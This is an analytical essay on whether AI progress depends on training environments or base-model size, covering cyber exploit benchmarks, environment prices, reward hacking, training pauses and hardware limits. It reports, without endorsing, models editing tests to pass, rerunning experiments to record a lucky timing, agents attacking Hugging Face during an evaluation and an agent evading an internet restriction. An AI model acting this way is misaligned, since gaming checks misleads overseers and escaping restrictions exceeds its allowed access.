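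This explanation can be tested. If the training environments made the difference, other developers should be able to reach similar attack skills with existing open models, and the researcher expected this within about a year, by the spring of 2027. If those skills require a model of Mythos's size, other developers will have to wait until they have a model that large.

The specific claim about training may already be wrong. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a news report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and the skills came from its training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. If so, new cybersecurity environments don't explain the jump. A weaker version of the claim is still plausible, that coding environments taught the model most of what an attacker needs to know, since tracing a crash through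 unfamiliar code is a large part of both fixing a bug and exploiting it.

The comparison with the smaller Opus 4.7 may also overstate how much size improved cybersecurity capabilities. Natural20's *So Anthropic just launched Opus 4.7* quotes Anthropic as saying that it experimented during training with ways to reduce that model's cyber capabilities in particular, so part of the gap between the two models may come from that training.

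### How large the cybersecurity jump was

Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI, an index that combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, can help show whether there was a spike in cybersecurity capability. Epoch compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The version of Mythos Preview that partners received in April was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

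Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of trend on Anthropic's general index. The two trend lines differ, because one follows a single company and the other follows the field, but the seven-month lead in cybersecurity has such a wide uncertainty interval that it is hard to distinguish from five months. Measured this way, the model was about as far ahead in cybersecurity as it was in general, which is what one would expect if a better base model improved performance on everything.

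Epoch AI also distinguished vulnerability discovery, which means finding a weakness in software, from exploit development, which means turning a known weakness into control over the program. The public debate had treated the two as one skill. The evidence of a leap in discovery is ambiguous. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model to look for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with a similar budget.

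The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of networking software, had reportedly already run several AI scanners over its code before Mythos Preview examined it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, which suggests that earlier AI tools would have found most of the flaws it can find. Epoch AI concluded that the model's clear advance was in developing exploits.

One of Anthropic's tests shows where in that process the advance came. The model starts from known crashes in Firefox 147 and tries to build a working exploit. It gets half marks for taking control of one of the processor's registers, roughly the point where a crash becomes useful to an attacker. It gets full marks for reading a secret file and copying it elsewhere. Each model made 250 attempts with its safeguards off. The last column is the second figure divided by the first.

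| Model | At least register control | Working exploit | Share carried through to a working exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 35.2% | 1.2% | 3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 8.8% | 13% |
| Mythos Preview | 86.8% | 70.8% | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 87.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.0% | 88.4% | 98% |

Opus 4.8 reached the halfway point in most attempts and then nearly always failed. Mythos Preview reached it somewhat more often and usually finished. A score that counts only working exploits therefore makes the models look much further apart than they are in the first half of the task.

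Compounding errors produce this kind of pattern, and a simple model of independent steps can test whether they could produce all of it. For the share carried through to rise from 13% to 82%, the error rate per step would have to fall to about a tenth, whatever the number of steps. That is a large improvement for two models only 2.8 points apart on the general index, a gap of about two and a half months of ordinary progress. Even if time horizons doubled every three months, they would grow less than twofold in that time, while the required drop in the error rate implies growth of about tenfold.

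So Mythos Preview probably had a skill needed in the second half of the task that Opus 4.8 mostly lacked, rather than only making fewer random slips. That skill could still have come from pretraining, because a larger model retains more rare technical material, and guides to exploiting memory errors are fairly rare. It could also have come from practice on hard coding problems.

### When a smaller tier caught up

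Opus 5, released in July 2026, weakens both simple explanations. Anthropic states that it did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks and that any skill at them probably came from general improvement. Yet Opus 5 produced six times as many working Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench, a test based on 41 flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome, Opus 5 produced 99 complete exploits across the two arms of the experiment, compared with 2 for Opus 4.8 and 132 for Mythos 5.

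A company can therefore get a large jump in cyber skills without building environments for them or moving to a higher tier. If general training could produce most of the Mythos Preview jump three and a half months later, cybersecurity practice isn't needed to explain that jump. But general training includes many coding environments, so the result is at least as much evidence for transfer between fields as for pretraining.

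Opus 5 was also the first Opus model to rise above Anthropic's old trend line. Its AECI of 162.1 was level with the 161.3 of Mythos 5, released about six weeks earlier, since both scores have confidence intervals several points wide. If size alone had put Mythos above the line, a smaller model should not have risen above it so soon afterward. Anthropic does not regard the Opus 5 result as a further acceleration, though it calls the evidence inconclusive.

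There are other possible explanations, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell which is correct. Opus 5 may be larger than earlier Opus models, since models with the same product name can differ in size. Anthropic may also have trained it partly on the output of Mythos, which would have given the smaller model some of the larger one's ability. Such distillation would make the larger base model more valuable than its own sales suggest, because it would also improve the models Anthropic trains afterwards.

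Anthropic attributes the cyber skills of both Opus 5 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 to general capability, but Sonnet 5's are far weaker, with no complete exploits on ExploitBench. If general training without cyber environments gives Opus 5 a great deal of skill and Sonnet 5 very little, something else matters. Size is the obvious candidate, although the two models may also have had different amounts of training.

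Mythos 5 finished nearly every Firefox exploit it got halfway through, while Opus 5 finished six in ten. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi attributes the difference partly to Anthropic's decision to keep cyber tasks out of Opus 5's training, and adds that most practical tasks don't need a model as large as Mythos. Both points could be true. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 still substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of the cyber tests in its card.

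The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, had early versions of Opus 5 attack three simulated networks from end to end, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt. On "The Last Ones", Opus 5 succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts and performed about as well as the Mythos models. On "Doing Life", which adds basic defences and which no model has completed, its best attempt reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any Mythos model. But on average it completed fewer steps than they did, and it was less consistent in the later stages.

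The smaller tier's best attempt was better but its average was worse, as one would expect on Nesov's view. The institute's sample is small, however, and its results are mixed. On a third network, which simulates an industrial control system, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model, including its successor, has succeeded. Opus 5 got further there on average than Mythos 5.

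### Uneven progress across kinds of work

If environments are the limit, gains should be largest where a laboratory can build and grade practice tasks, while a better base model should help in every field.

Some researchers think that environments and expert data explain most of the progress so far, and that much of what people call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Companies pay experts to write down how they solve problems, then build environments around that work and train models on the result. One researcher compared this to earlier expert systems, in which programmers tried to write human expertise into software by hand. Like Patel, this researcher took the need for expert help as a sign that models still can't learn as people do, and came to expect AGI somewhat later.

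People who expect faster change can accept the same facts. A company that keeps finding skills its models lack, building environments for them and including those in its next training run might automate most jobs within a decade, even if the models never learn as efficiently as people do. Skills also carry over to some extent. Claude, for instance, got better at Pokémon, apparently without training on it. And if AI systems help build the environments, each new field will cost less than the last. The disagreement comes down to two figures that aren't public: how much it costs to train models for an ordinary profession as thoroughly as they have been trained for coding, and how much of that training carries over to the next profession.

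AI research is the best-documented case, because Anthropic tests its models on it and also uses them for it every day. The tests and daily use give very different impressions. On research tasks with a numerical score, such as making code run as fast as possible, Mythos Preview passed the mark that Anthropic equates with 40 hours of expert work on two of the three tasks with such a mark. But in a survey of 18 staff, only one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four others thought it had an even chance of being able to do so after three months of work on its scaffold. The weaknesses staff reported included managing a vague week-long task, checking its own work and judging which ideas were worth pursuing.

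An outside group saw the same contrast within a single problem. It gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning task whose solution depended on five insights. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of them, and Opus 4.6 found two. The group thought an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to find those four. But it also noted that Mythos Preview judged its own ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. The task's clear goal and quick feedback made it unusually suitable for an AI.

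A few months later, Anthropic reviewed how much its models were speeding up its own work and found that the gains were mostly in carrying out engineering and much weaker in research judgement. This supports the environments view, because engineering is easy to grade and research judgement is very hard to grade. It is less clear that more environments would solve the problem, since a laboratory can't simply commission tasks that train research judgement if no grader can recognise it.

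The failures Anthropic published aren't mostly about missing knowledge either. A user who asked Mythos Preview to write a technical tutorial found four independent errors in it, some of them after twice asking for a fact-check. Each time, the model worked out the right answer once the user questioned it, so it had the knowledge but had failed to check. In another case, a user asked whether Anthropic's API accepts two user messages in a row. The model gave two confident, contradictory explanations before the user suggested that it run a test, which took one API call.

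A better habit of checking would have prevented both failures, and a good environment could in principle reward that habit. But Anthropic has had several people working full time on such failures for months, and the problems persisted in the larger tier. Some of them may even come from reinforcement learning. After speeding up a program, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeats of identical code, to get a lucky timing it could record as a new best. A model might well learn to do this from training tasks whose graders reward the best number.

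Models can also check their work too much. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 and an early version of Opus 5 to run a protein-design project on their own for 24 hours with a budget of $10,000. The models had to design 30 proteins that bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. The early Opus 5 tried twice, at different effort settings, and got stuck verifying its own work both times. One run abandoned the hard part of the goal and delivered 17 unranked designs. The other delivered nothing and did no visible work for its last eight hours.

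The two models have practically the same score on an index built from dozens of benchmarks, but one finished a day-long project and the other failed twice. Most benchmarks consist of shorter tasks with clearer goals. A forecaster who followed only the index would have rated the models as equal and missed the difference that matters most to someone who wants to hand over a whole day's work. Three runs are weak evidence, though, and the final version of Opus 5 might do better.

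## What builders and buyers of environments report

The companies that sell environments know part of what it costs to prepare a model for a new profession. They know their prices, what their customers reject, and what stops them from producing more. They know much less about how far an environment improves a model, and they profit when laboratories believe that good environments are scarce.

### What the interviews found

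Barber and Denain published their interviews in early 2026. They held calls with nine of the 18 people and got written answers from the other nine. The prices in their account vary a great deal:

| Purchase | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| An unusually complex software task | up to $20,000, but rarely |
| A copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
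| One contract, per quarter | often six or seven figures |

The range for ordinary tasks is the best supported of these figures, because several interviewees agreed on it. The website price comes from SemiAnalysis, and the Slack figure comes from one interviewee. Two founders agreed that exclusive use costs four or five times as much.

An expensive environment may still be cheap per task. If a laboratory uses a $300,000 copy of Slack for 300 tasks, the copy adds $1,000 to the cost of each task. Simple website copies are a small expense for a large company. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of them to train ChatGPT Agent. At $20,000 each, a hundred copies cost $2 million.

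Buyers also specify how hard the tasks should be. Several interviewees wanted the model to pass each task at least 2% or 3% of the time, since it learns nothing from a task it always fails. One suggested dropping a task once the pass rate reaches about 70%. Some wanted a few tasks that the model does not yet pass, because these may become learnable later in training. But a pass rate of zero can mean that the task is impossible, so the seller may have to pay a second expert to solve it without seeing the answer. Tasks that the current model always fails therefore need the most human checking, and they will also be the most useful for the next model.

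Interviews with eighteen people can establish roughly what things cost and what buyers complain about, particularly where a seller and a buyer agree, but not what limits AI progress. A founder sees strong demand for environments but not what the laboratory would have achieved by spending the same money on pretraining. One founder found it hard to say whether customers used the environments for reinforcement learning or to collect good solutions for the model to imitate. Some of the testimony is more credible because it goes against the sellers' interests, such as the statements that many environments on the market were useless and that laboratories were building more of their own.

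### Reward hacking and quality control

The interviewees' main worry about quality was reward hacking, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Dylan Patel and AJ, SemiAnalysis, 2025) describes the problem in a released product, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes edited the tests it was supposed to pass instead of fixing the code. Anthropic's first countermeasures only partly worked. For Claude 4, it improved the environments, clarified the reward signals and monitored for cheating, and the behaviour became much rarer.

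So better environments can make a model more dependable in ordinary use, an improvement that forecasters on the other side of the dispute usually expect from a better base model. The two Claude models may have differed in other ways, but a larger base model would not obviously have fixed the fault. It might even have made the problem worse, since a more capable model can find loopholes that an earlier one missed. Environments therefore need retesting with each new model, even if they were sound for the previous one.

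Builders rarely find all the loopholes in advance. Patel and AJ note that engineers tend to discover a flaw only after the model has exploited it, and Barber and Denain quote a founder who said it took "many many iterations" to make a grader robust. People who grade against a written rubric, or have another model do it, also have to decide what good work looks like. A program can confirm that a spreadsheet contains the right total, but it can't as easily confirm that a banker would send the spreadsheet to a client.

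Running the environments at scale is its own engineering problem. Patel and AJ explain that most run on ordinary servers, separate from the expensive chips that run the model. If an environment responds slowly, the model spends much of each rollout waiting. A task that lasts several hours must also survive lost connections and crashes, and agents on real websites run into tests designed to keep bots out. Longer tasks make all of this harder, and they slow training because each update has to wait for the rollouts to finish.

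Most of the difficulty in producing more environments seems to be in managing people. "Finding the experts isn't that hard," one founder told Barber and Denain, but supervising them and checking their work is. Contractors may use a language model to write the tasks they are paid to invent. Another founder said the company could earn more if it could produce more tasks of the required quality. A lab researcher complained about website copies that were made with AI and had barely been tested.

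This is good evidence that the supply of dependable tasks grows more slowly than the total supply. Models wouldn't necessarily improve much faster if the supply of dependable tasks caught up, because that depends on how much they learn from each additional task.

### How much compute a task uses

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, tried to work out how much a laboratory should pay for a task. They wrote for Mechanize, a startup that sells coding environments. They started from the $15 that customers paid for a million tokens of output from Grok 4, a model made by xAI, and expected rollouts to average about 500,000 tokens within a year:

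- One rollout costs $7.50.
- A group of 64 rollouts, the number DeepSeek used to train R1, costs $480.
- If the laboratory uses the task five times across its research and production runs, the total is $2,400.

When they wrote in August 2025, rollouts averaged about 100,000 tokens, so the same calculation gave $480 for all five uses. The $2,400 figure was therefore a projection, although Barber and Denain later quoted it as an estimate of what labs spend.

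Erdil and colleagues argue that data and compute are complements, so a laboratory that skimps on one wastes money on the other. Suppose it can buy a task for $100 or a better one for $1,000, and training on either uses $2,400 of compute. The totals are $2,500 and $3,400, so the better task is worth buying if the model learns at least 36% more from it. If the compute cost only $100, the totals would be $200 and $1,100, and the model would have to learn at least 5.5 times as much from the better task.

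The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the compute figure. In 2025, Greenblatt independently guessed that a hard software task needed 100 to 1,000 rollouts at 10 cents to $1 each, or $10 to $1,000 in total. Mechanize's 320 rollouts fall within his range, so the two disagree almost entirely about the cost per rollout.

Mechanize's $7.50 probably overstates what a laboratory pays to run its chips. Tom's Hardware calculates in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving customers for each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. At that ratio, $2,400 of tokens would cost about $360 to produce. Erdil and colleagues use the sale price because a laboratory that trains on its chips gives up the chance to rent them out. The sale price is reasonable for a company like Anthropic, which told investors that customers wanted more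 compute than it had, but the lower figure is more accurate for a company with idle chips.

They predicted that labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models by about August 2026. Greenblatt agreed that spending would rise but thought their forecast overstated the average by a factor of ten or more, which would mean a few hundred dollars. About half a year later, Barber and Denain heard figures of $200 to $2,000, which fall between the two forecasts.

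Mechanize stands to gain if laboratories accept its argument. Readers can check the arithmetic, but the claim that cheap tasks are bad is a judgement about the market where the company competes. If automation makes good tasks cheap, a low price will no longer be a sign of wasted compute. The generated environments that DeepSeek used, for instance, improved its model's use of unfamiliar tools.

### What spending can show

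In September 2025, *The Information* reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with projections that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on compute for research and development in 2026. By that comparison, environments cost about a twentieth as much as compute. (OpenAI's entire research and development bill for 2025 also came to about $19 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), but that is a broader measure for an earlier year.)

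The comparison mixes two companies, and discussing a purchase is different from making it. Anthropic's own accounts allow a closer comparison. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company used at least $5.93 billion of compute for training, research and internal work in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic spent the $1 billion evenly over the year, it spent about a twelfth as much on environments as on this compute. But in the first half of 2025, compute for these uses cost about $1.20 billion, or $2.4 billion a year. When Anthropic's managers discussed the purchase, $1 billion would have been around 40% of that annual rate, so they can hardly have considered environments a minor expense.

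Greenblatt thought a company might reasonably spend 5% of its budget on environments, which for the largest companies could easily be the same $1 billion. That would buy 10 million environments at $100 each, a million at $1,000 or 100,000 at $10,000. He added that builders often make many similar environments from one design, so it makes sense to put a lot of work into each design.

At Barber and Denain's prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. DeepSeek took 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub for DeepSeek-V3.2, so even the smaller number is about 20 times as many. If Mechanize's figure is right, the compute to train on 500,000 expensive tasks would cost $1.2 billion, slightly more than the tasks themselves, and the compute for 5 million cheap ones would cost $12 billion.

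A lab that buys $200 tasks and uses $2,400 of compute on each spends a twelfth as much on tasks as on compute, whether it is short of tasks, chips or neither. The ratio depends on how the lab trains, and we can't tell from it how much the lab would gain from more tasks or more compute.

Suppose a laboratory has $240 million of compute a quarter, enough to train on 100,000 tasks at $2,400 each, but its reviewers can check only 50,000. Those 50,000 tasks cost $1,000 each, or $50 million in total. Tasks are the limit here, although they cost about a fifth as much as the compute. With twice the compute, the laboratory could run more rollouts on the same tasks, which adds little. It would need twice as many reviewers to double its useful practice material. If it takes a year of working with good reviewers to become one, the laboratory can't remove the limit quickly by paying more.

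If good tasks were severely scarce, their price would probably rise until environments took a larger share of the budget. That hasn't happened, but this is only weak evidence against a severe shortage, because buyers often can't tell a good task from a bad one until a model has trained on it, and nobody pays much extra for quality they can't see. Anthropic also works to keep prices down. SemiAnalysis believes it uses more than a dozen suppliers partly to make them compete, and that investors' money then subsidises what the suppliers sell.

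High prices for environments don't prove that environments are a bottleneck. A faithful copy of Slack would be expensive even if every lab had more environments than it could use, because building one takes a lot of engineering. Exclusive rights raise an environment's price without making it more useful for training. Labs may also pay well for training in finance or office software because customers will pay for those skills, even if the training does little for a model's general ability.

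Expert labour doesn't look scarce enough to stop growth. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that OpenAI expects to spend nearly $440 billion on training by the end of the decade. A twentieth of that is $22 billion. If two thirds of the $22 billion went to experts at $100 an hour, it would pay for about 150 million hours, or some 15,000 people working full time for five years. A company with that budget could find 15,000 professionals, but the founders' complaints raise the question of whether it could supervise them well.

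### Sales in 2026

The market grew quickly during 2026, but the published figures mix environments with other products. The best-documented seller is Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce training data and assess models. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *The Information*, reports that Mercor's revenue in the first half of the year was $614 million, up 70% on a year earlier, with about 91% coming from model developers. Its June revenue was equivalent to $2 billion a year.

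Mercor's modest gross margin suggests that its buyers are mostly paying for professionals' time. About two thirds of its revenue goes to its contractors, and its gross margin in the second quarter was 33%. If the company owned something that laboratories badly needed and nobody else could supply, it should be able to charge well above its costs.

In July, Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup that builds simulated workplaces. The purchase shows that a large data seller wanted to offer environments. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) points out that Mercor's chief executive had earlier invested in Deeptune, so the purchase price would be a poor guide to the value of environments. In November, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Scale AI, another large seller, said early in the year that nearly half of its new data-training projects involved environments.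 That is a count of projects, so it doesn't measure their revenue.

Halluminate, a nine-person company that builds environments for financial work, is the clearest sign that some specialists can charge a great deal. Its chief executive claims that four of the five leading closed-model laboratories in the United States are customers, that the company is profitable, and that its annualised revenue is in the mid-eight figures, according to *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026). At $50 million, that would be more than $5 million per employee, though the company also uses outside experts. If the figures are right, well-made environments for finance may be scarcer than professional labour in general.

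In August, Halluminate tested seven leading models on 88 tasks from simulated company acquisitions, and the best averaged 51%. In one task, the agent had to revise a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes while the terms of the deal kept changing. Agents left out required changes, chose the wrong method of analysis or relied on information that a later message had replaced. Choosing the wrong method looks like a missing skill that practice in finance could teach. Overlooking a later email may be an ordinary slip, and a better base model might help with that as much as another environment would. Halluminate sells training environments, so the low scores also serve as advertising for its product.

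Halluminate's chief executive, Jerry Wu, estimates that his environments must double in complexity every six to eight months to remain useful to the best models, or grow roughly three to four times as complex each year. If building costs rose at the same rate, a laboratory would have to triple or quadruple its spending each year just to buy the same number of useful environments. Wu has an obvious interest in this forecast, but it fits the interviewees' practice of discarding tasks once the model passes them too often.

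### Environments that AI builds

Builders could avoid these costs if AI systems did most of the work, and in coding they already do much of it. SemiAnalysis describes a public system called SWE-rebench, which it thinks resembles what laboratories use. The system starts with about 450,000 proposed changes to software on GitHub. After filtering them, it uses a language model to read each project's files and write installation instructions. It then runs the tests before and after a human programmer's fix, and keeps a task only if at least one test fails beforehand, all the failing tests pass afterwards and no other test breaks. About 21,000 tasks, or 5%, remain.

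Another system, SWE-smith, makes new bugs instead of collecting old ones. A language model introduces a subtle error or undoes an earlier repair, or a simple program removes a loop. If the change breaks at least one existing test, it becomes a new task. A laboratory could use both methods on the same private code. SemiAnalysis believes buyers have acquired failed startups just to get their code.

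These systems work because software projects come with tests, so a program can throw out bad candidate tasks without an expert. The checks confirm that a task has a solution and that the broken code fails, but not that the tests would reject a clumsy or dishonest fix, so the model may still learn to satisfy weak tests. Erdil and colleagues also expect generated tasks to be less varied and to give a weaker signal than handmade ones.

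Automation is less advanced where no such tests exist. SemiAnalysis found that people still wrote most grading rubrics at the start of 2026, though some startups were trying to have models write them. Public prices mainly cover environments that people build or supervise, so it is hard to tell how much automation saves. PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) reports that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries. That suggests Mercor, which is known for supplying human experts, uses AI heavily, but its employees' salaries are small compared with its payments to contractors.

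In 2025, Greenblatt tried to estimate when AI systems could build good environments mostly by themselves. He guessed that engineers need a few days to create a new kind of high-quality environment, so an AI would need an 80% time horizon of at least 24 hours, which he expected in perhaps three years. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was a little over an hour. Reaching 24 hours would take about four and a half more doublings. If horizons double every four months, that puts it in the second half of 2027, and if they double every seven, in the second half of 2028.

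His threshold is a rough guess, and the reliability required probably depends on how easily someone can spot a failure. SWE-rebench discards 95% of its candidates and still produces thousands of usable tasks, so an unreliable builder is good enough when a program can check its work. In finance or law, an AI that succeeds 80% of the time would leave one environment in five defective, and an expert would have to find the defective ones. Automation may therefore relieve the shortage in coding years before it does in professions where the interviewees already find quality control hardest.

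Greenblatt doesn't expect a sudden jump when AI systems become able to build environments alone. By then, they will have spent years helping people build them, and each improvement will already have contributed to the trend. He also suspects that much of what laboratories learn about making environments won't help much with models several years later. If so, laboratories will have to keep relearning how to make them.

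### Pauses in training

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training even though they had the environments, compute and strong base models to continue. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios reported in August, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, that OpenAI had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning it aimed at deployment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that it held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. At the end of August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

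OpenAI paused training again in September, after an agent in a training run got around a restriction on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, the company also paused all other training in which its most capable models use tools. It gave no end date and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards.

These pauses limit the use of environments rather than their supply. They interrupt agent training, but a laboratory can continue pretraining, which doesn't require a model to take actions. Laboratories are most likely to switch off long, realistic environments with access to powerful tools, which are also the ones they most want for training agents. A stronger base model is harder to contain because it is better at finding a way out.

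A delay of a few weeks hardly matters to a forecast covering several years, but an open-ended pause could. If agents improve more slowly in late 2026, forecasters should check how long laboratories kept their environments switched off before attributing the slowdown to the environments themselves or the base model.

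## What each hardware generation makes possible

A laboratory can train only the models that its chips can run, however many environments it has. New chips allow a larger base model for the same few months of pretraining, and they let the laboratory serve that model to customers at a reasonable speed. They also make rollouts faster and cheaper, which matters because a model won't learn much from even a good task if each attempt takes all day. A forecaster who thinks environments are the limit therefore has as much reason to follow chip deliveries as one who thinks the base model is.

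### How large a model fits

To generate text, AI chips need the model's weights in high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to each chip. The largest models need far more of it than one chip has, so companies split them across many chips, which must constantly exchange data. Engineers call a group of chips with links fast enough for this a scale-up system. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, the standard in 2023, has 0.64 terabytes (TB) of high-bandwidth memory, while a GB200 NVL72 rack has about 14 TB.

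A model's weights can't fill all of the chips' memory, because the chips also store intermediate results for every request in a key-value cache, which grows with the length of the text. Nesov assumes that half the memory goes to weights and that each parameter takes half a byte, which requires heavy compression. At that rate, a terabyte of memory has room for a trillion parameters. Two linked H100 servers can hold a model of about 1.3 trillion parameters, and two GB200 racks can hold one of about 28 trillion.

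A company could link more than two systems, but the model would slow down. The chips have to read the weights and the cache on every pass through the model, and systems in a chain work one after another, each handling some of the layers. Suppose each system takes T milliseconds to read its whole memory, half of which holds weights and half cache. In a chain of N systems, a request waits N × T/2 for the weights. It waits only T/2 in total for the cache, because each system reads the cache just for the 1/N of requests it is handling at that moment. One pass therefore takes at least (N + 1) × T/2.

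Nesov wants a model to produce up to 80 tokens per second. He assumes the model guesses a few tokens ahead and checks them together, which yields three tokens per pass. Each pass can therefore take at most 37.5 milliseconds. A GB200 rack reads its memory in 24 milliseconds. Two racks need 36 milliseconds per pass and three need 48, so at most two racks can be chained. The table applies the same rule to other systems.

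| Scale-up system | Memory | Time to read it | Longest chain | Largest model (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 0.64 TB | 20 ms | 2 | 1.3 trillion |
| H200 server | 1.1 TB | 30 ms | 1 | 1.1 trillion |
| GB200 NVL72 | 14 TB | 24 ms | 2 | 28 trillion |
| GB300 NVL72 | 20 TB | 36 ms | 1 | 20 trillion |
| Rubin NVL72 | 21 TB | 13 ms | 4 | 83 trillion |
| Rubin Ultra, Kyber rack | 110 TB | 13 ms | 4 | 440 trillion |

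Memory capacity alone is a poor guide to how large a model the hardware supports. The GB300 has more memory than the GB200 but reads it no faster, so by this rule it supports a smaller model. Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, has about the same capacity as the GB300 but reads it in about a third of the time and supports a model four times as large. Asianet Newsable's *Super Micro Starts Shipping Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 Racks* gives Rubin's capacity as 20.7 TB per rack.

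Google's chips, called TPUs, come in larger groups. The smallest pod of TPUv7 (Ironwood) links 256 chips with about 50 TB of memory, enough for a model of 50 trillion parameters without any chain, and the largest links 9,216 chips. Based on the hardware each company had, Nesov thinks Google and Anthropic were already serving models with several trillion parameters in late 2025, on earlier TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. He thinks OpenAI had to keep the smaller GPT-5 as its main model because it had mostly small Nvidia servers.

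Models also stayed small for a while for a simpler reason. According to Epoch AI's *frontier language models have become much smaller*, demand after the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4 made serving such a large part of the cost that developers preferred smaller models trained on more text. Meta's Llama 3 70B, for example, used much more training compute than Llama 2 70B but was no larger. Companies might have done this even with plenty of memory.

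The limit is also less strict than it appears in the table. A reader pointed out to Nesov that DeepSeek's recommended setup for serving DeepSeek-V3 spreads the model over 320 chips in 40 ordinary servers. That works because the servers exchange data at every layer instead of passing a request down a chain. Nesov doubts that this would keep a much larger model fast and cheap, because each layer adds a network delay. He treats his figures as soft upper bounds, and they exclude the time spent on networking and arithmetic.

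### Slow models get less practice

OpenAI may have trained GPT-4.5 too early for its hardware. If the model had about 7 trillion parameters, as Nesov guesses, it would have needed five of the eight-chip servers available at its release and could have produced at most 44 tokens per second. A rollout of 500,000 tokens would then take 3.2 hours, compared with 1.7 hours at 80 tokens per second. If every update waited for such a rollout to finish, a month of reinforcement learning would allow about 230 updates instead of 410. Laboratories can overlap rollouts with updates, so the real loss would be smaller. But running more rollouts in parallel doesn't fully make up for having fewer updates.

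Hardware can't fully explain why OpenAI didn't release a version of GPT-4.5 with long reasoning training. OpenAI had many more GB200 racks a year later and still hadn't released one, and Nesov has no explanation for that.

The first racks of a new hardware generation usually arrive several months to a year before the bulk of them. These are too few to serve a very large model to millions of people but can be enough to train one. A laboratory can therefore use them for reinforcement learning on its next model, then release the model when it has enough racks to serve it.

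More memory also allows longer rollouts, because it leaves room for a larger cache. In 2025 reasoning models mostly wrote 20,000 to 50,000 tokens before answering, although some could accept a million tokens. Nesov suggests that reinforcement learning might teach models to use much more than that well. At 40,000 tokens a day, three years of experience on a job comes to 44 million tokens. If a model could hold all of that and use it well, it would have a crude form of the continual learning that Patel finds missing. This depends on training methods as well as memory.

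### From 10 trillion parameters to 1,400 trillion

Nesov, an outside analyst, projects model sizes up to 2031 by combining the memory limit with estimates of compute and data. Most of the inputs are guesses at figures that companies don't disclose.

He starts with the compute that a company can devote to one pretraining run lasting three months. For 2026 he puts this at 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, based on data centres drawing about 300 megawatts. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. Modern models contain many specialised parts and use only some of them for any one token, so the rule counts only these active parameters. When one parameter in eight is active, Nesov estimates that the best use of compute is 120 tokens of training data per active parameter. That gives:

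6 × N × 120N = 1.3 × 10²⁷

N, the number of active parameters, is then about 1.3 trillion. The whole model has eight times as many parameters, about 10 trillion, and needs 160 trillion tokens of data.

Nesov expects companies to activate only one parameter in thirty from 2028, since larger racks will have room for the rest. This raises the ideal amount of data to 240 tokens per active parameter. He assumes that a company has at most 200 trillion distinct tokens, which is too few from 2027 onward. The 2028 run would ideally use 3.7 trillion active parameters and 900 trillion tokens, or 4.5 times the supply. Nesov splits the shortfall equally between model size and repetition, so the model is 2.1 times as large as the ideal and trains on the data 2.1 times (2.1 is the square root of 4.5).

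| Year | Pretraining operations | Tokens wanted | Passes through the data | Active parameters | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 160 trillion | 1 | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 350 trillion | 1.3 | 3.8 trillion | 30 trillion |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 900 trillion | 2.1 | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion |
| 2029 | 8 × 10²⁸ | 1,800 trillion | 2.9 | 22 trillion | 650 trillion |
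| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 3,000 trillion | 3.9 | 48 trillion | 1,400 trillion |

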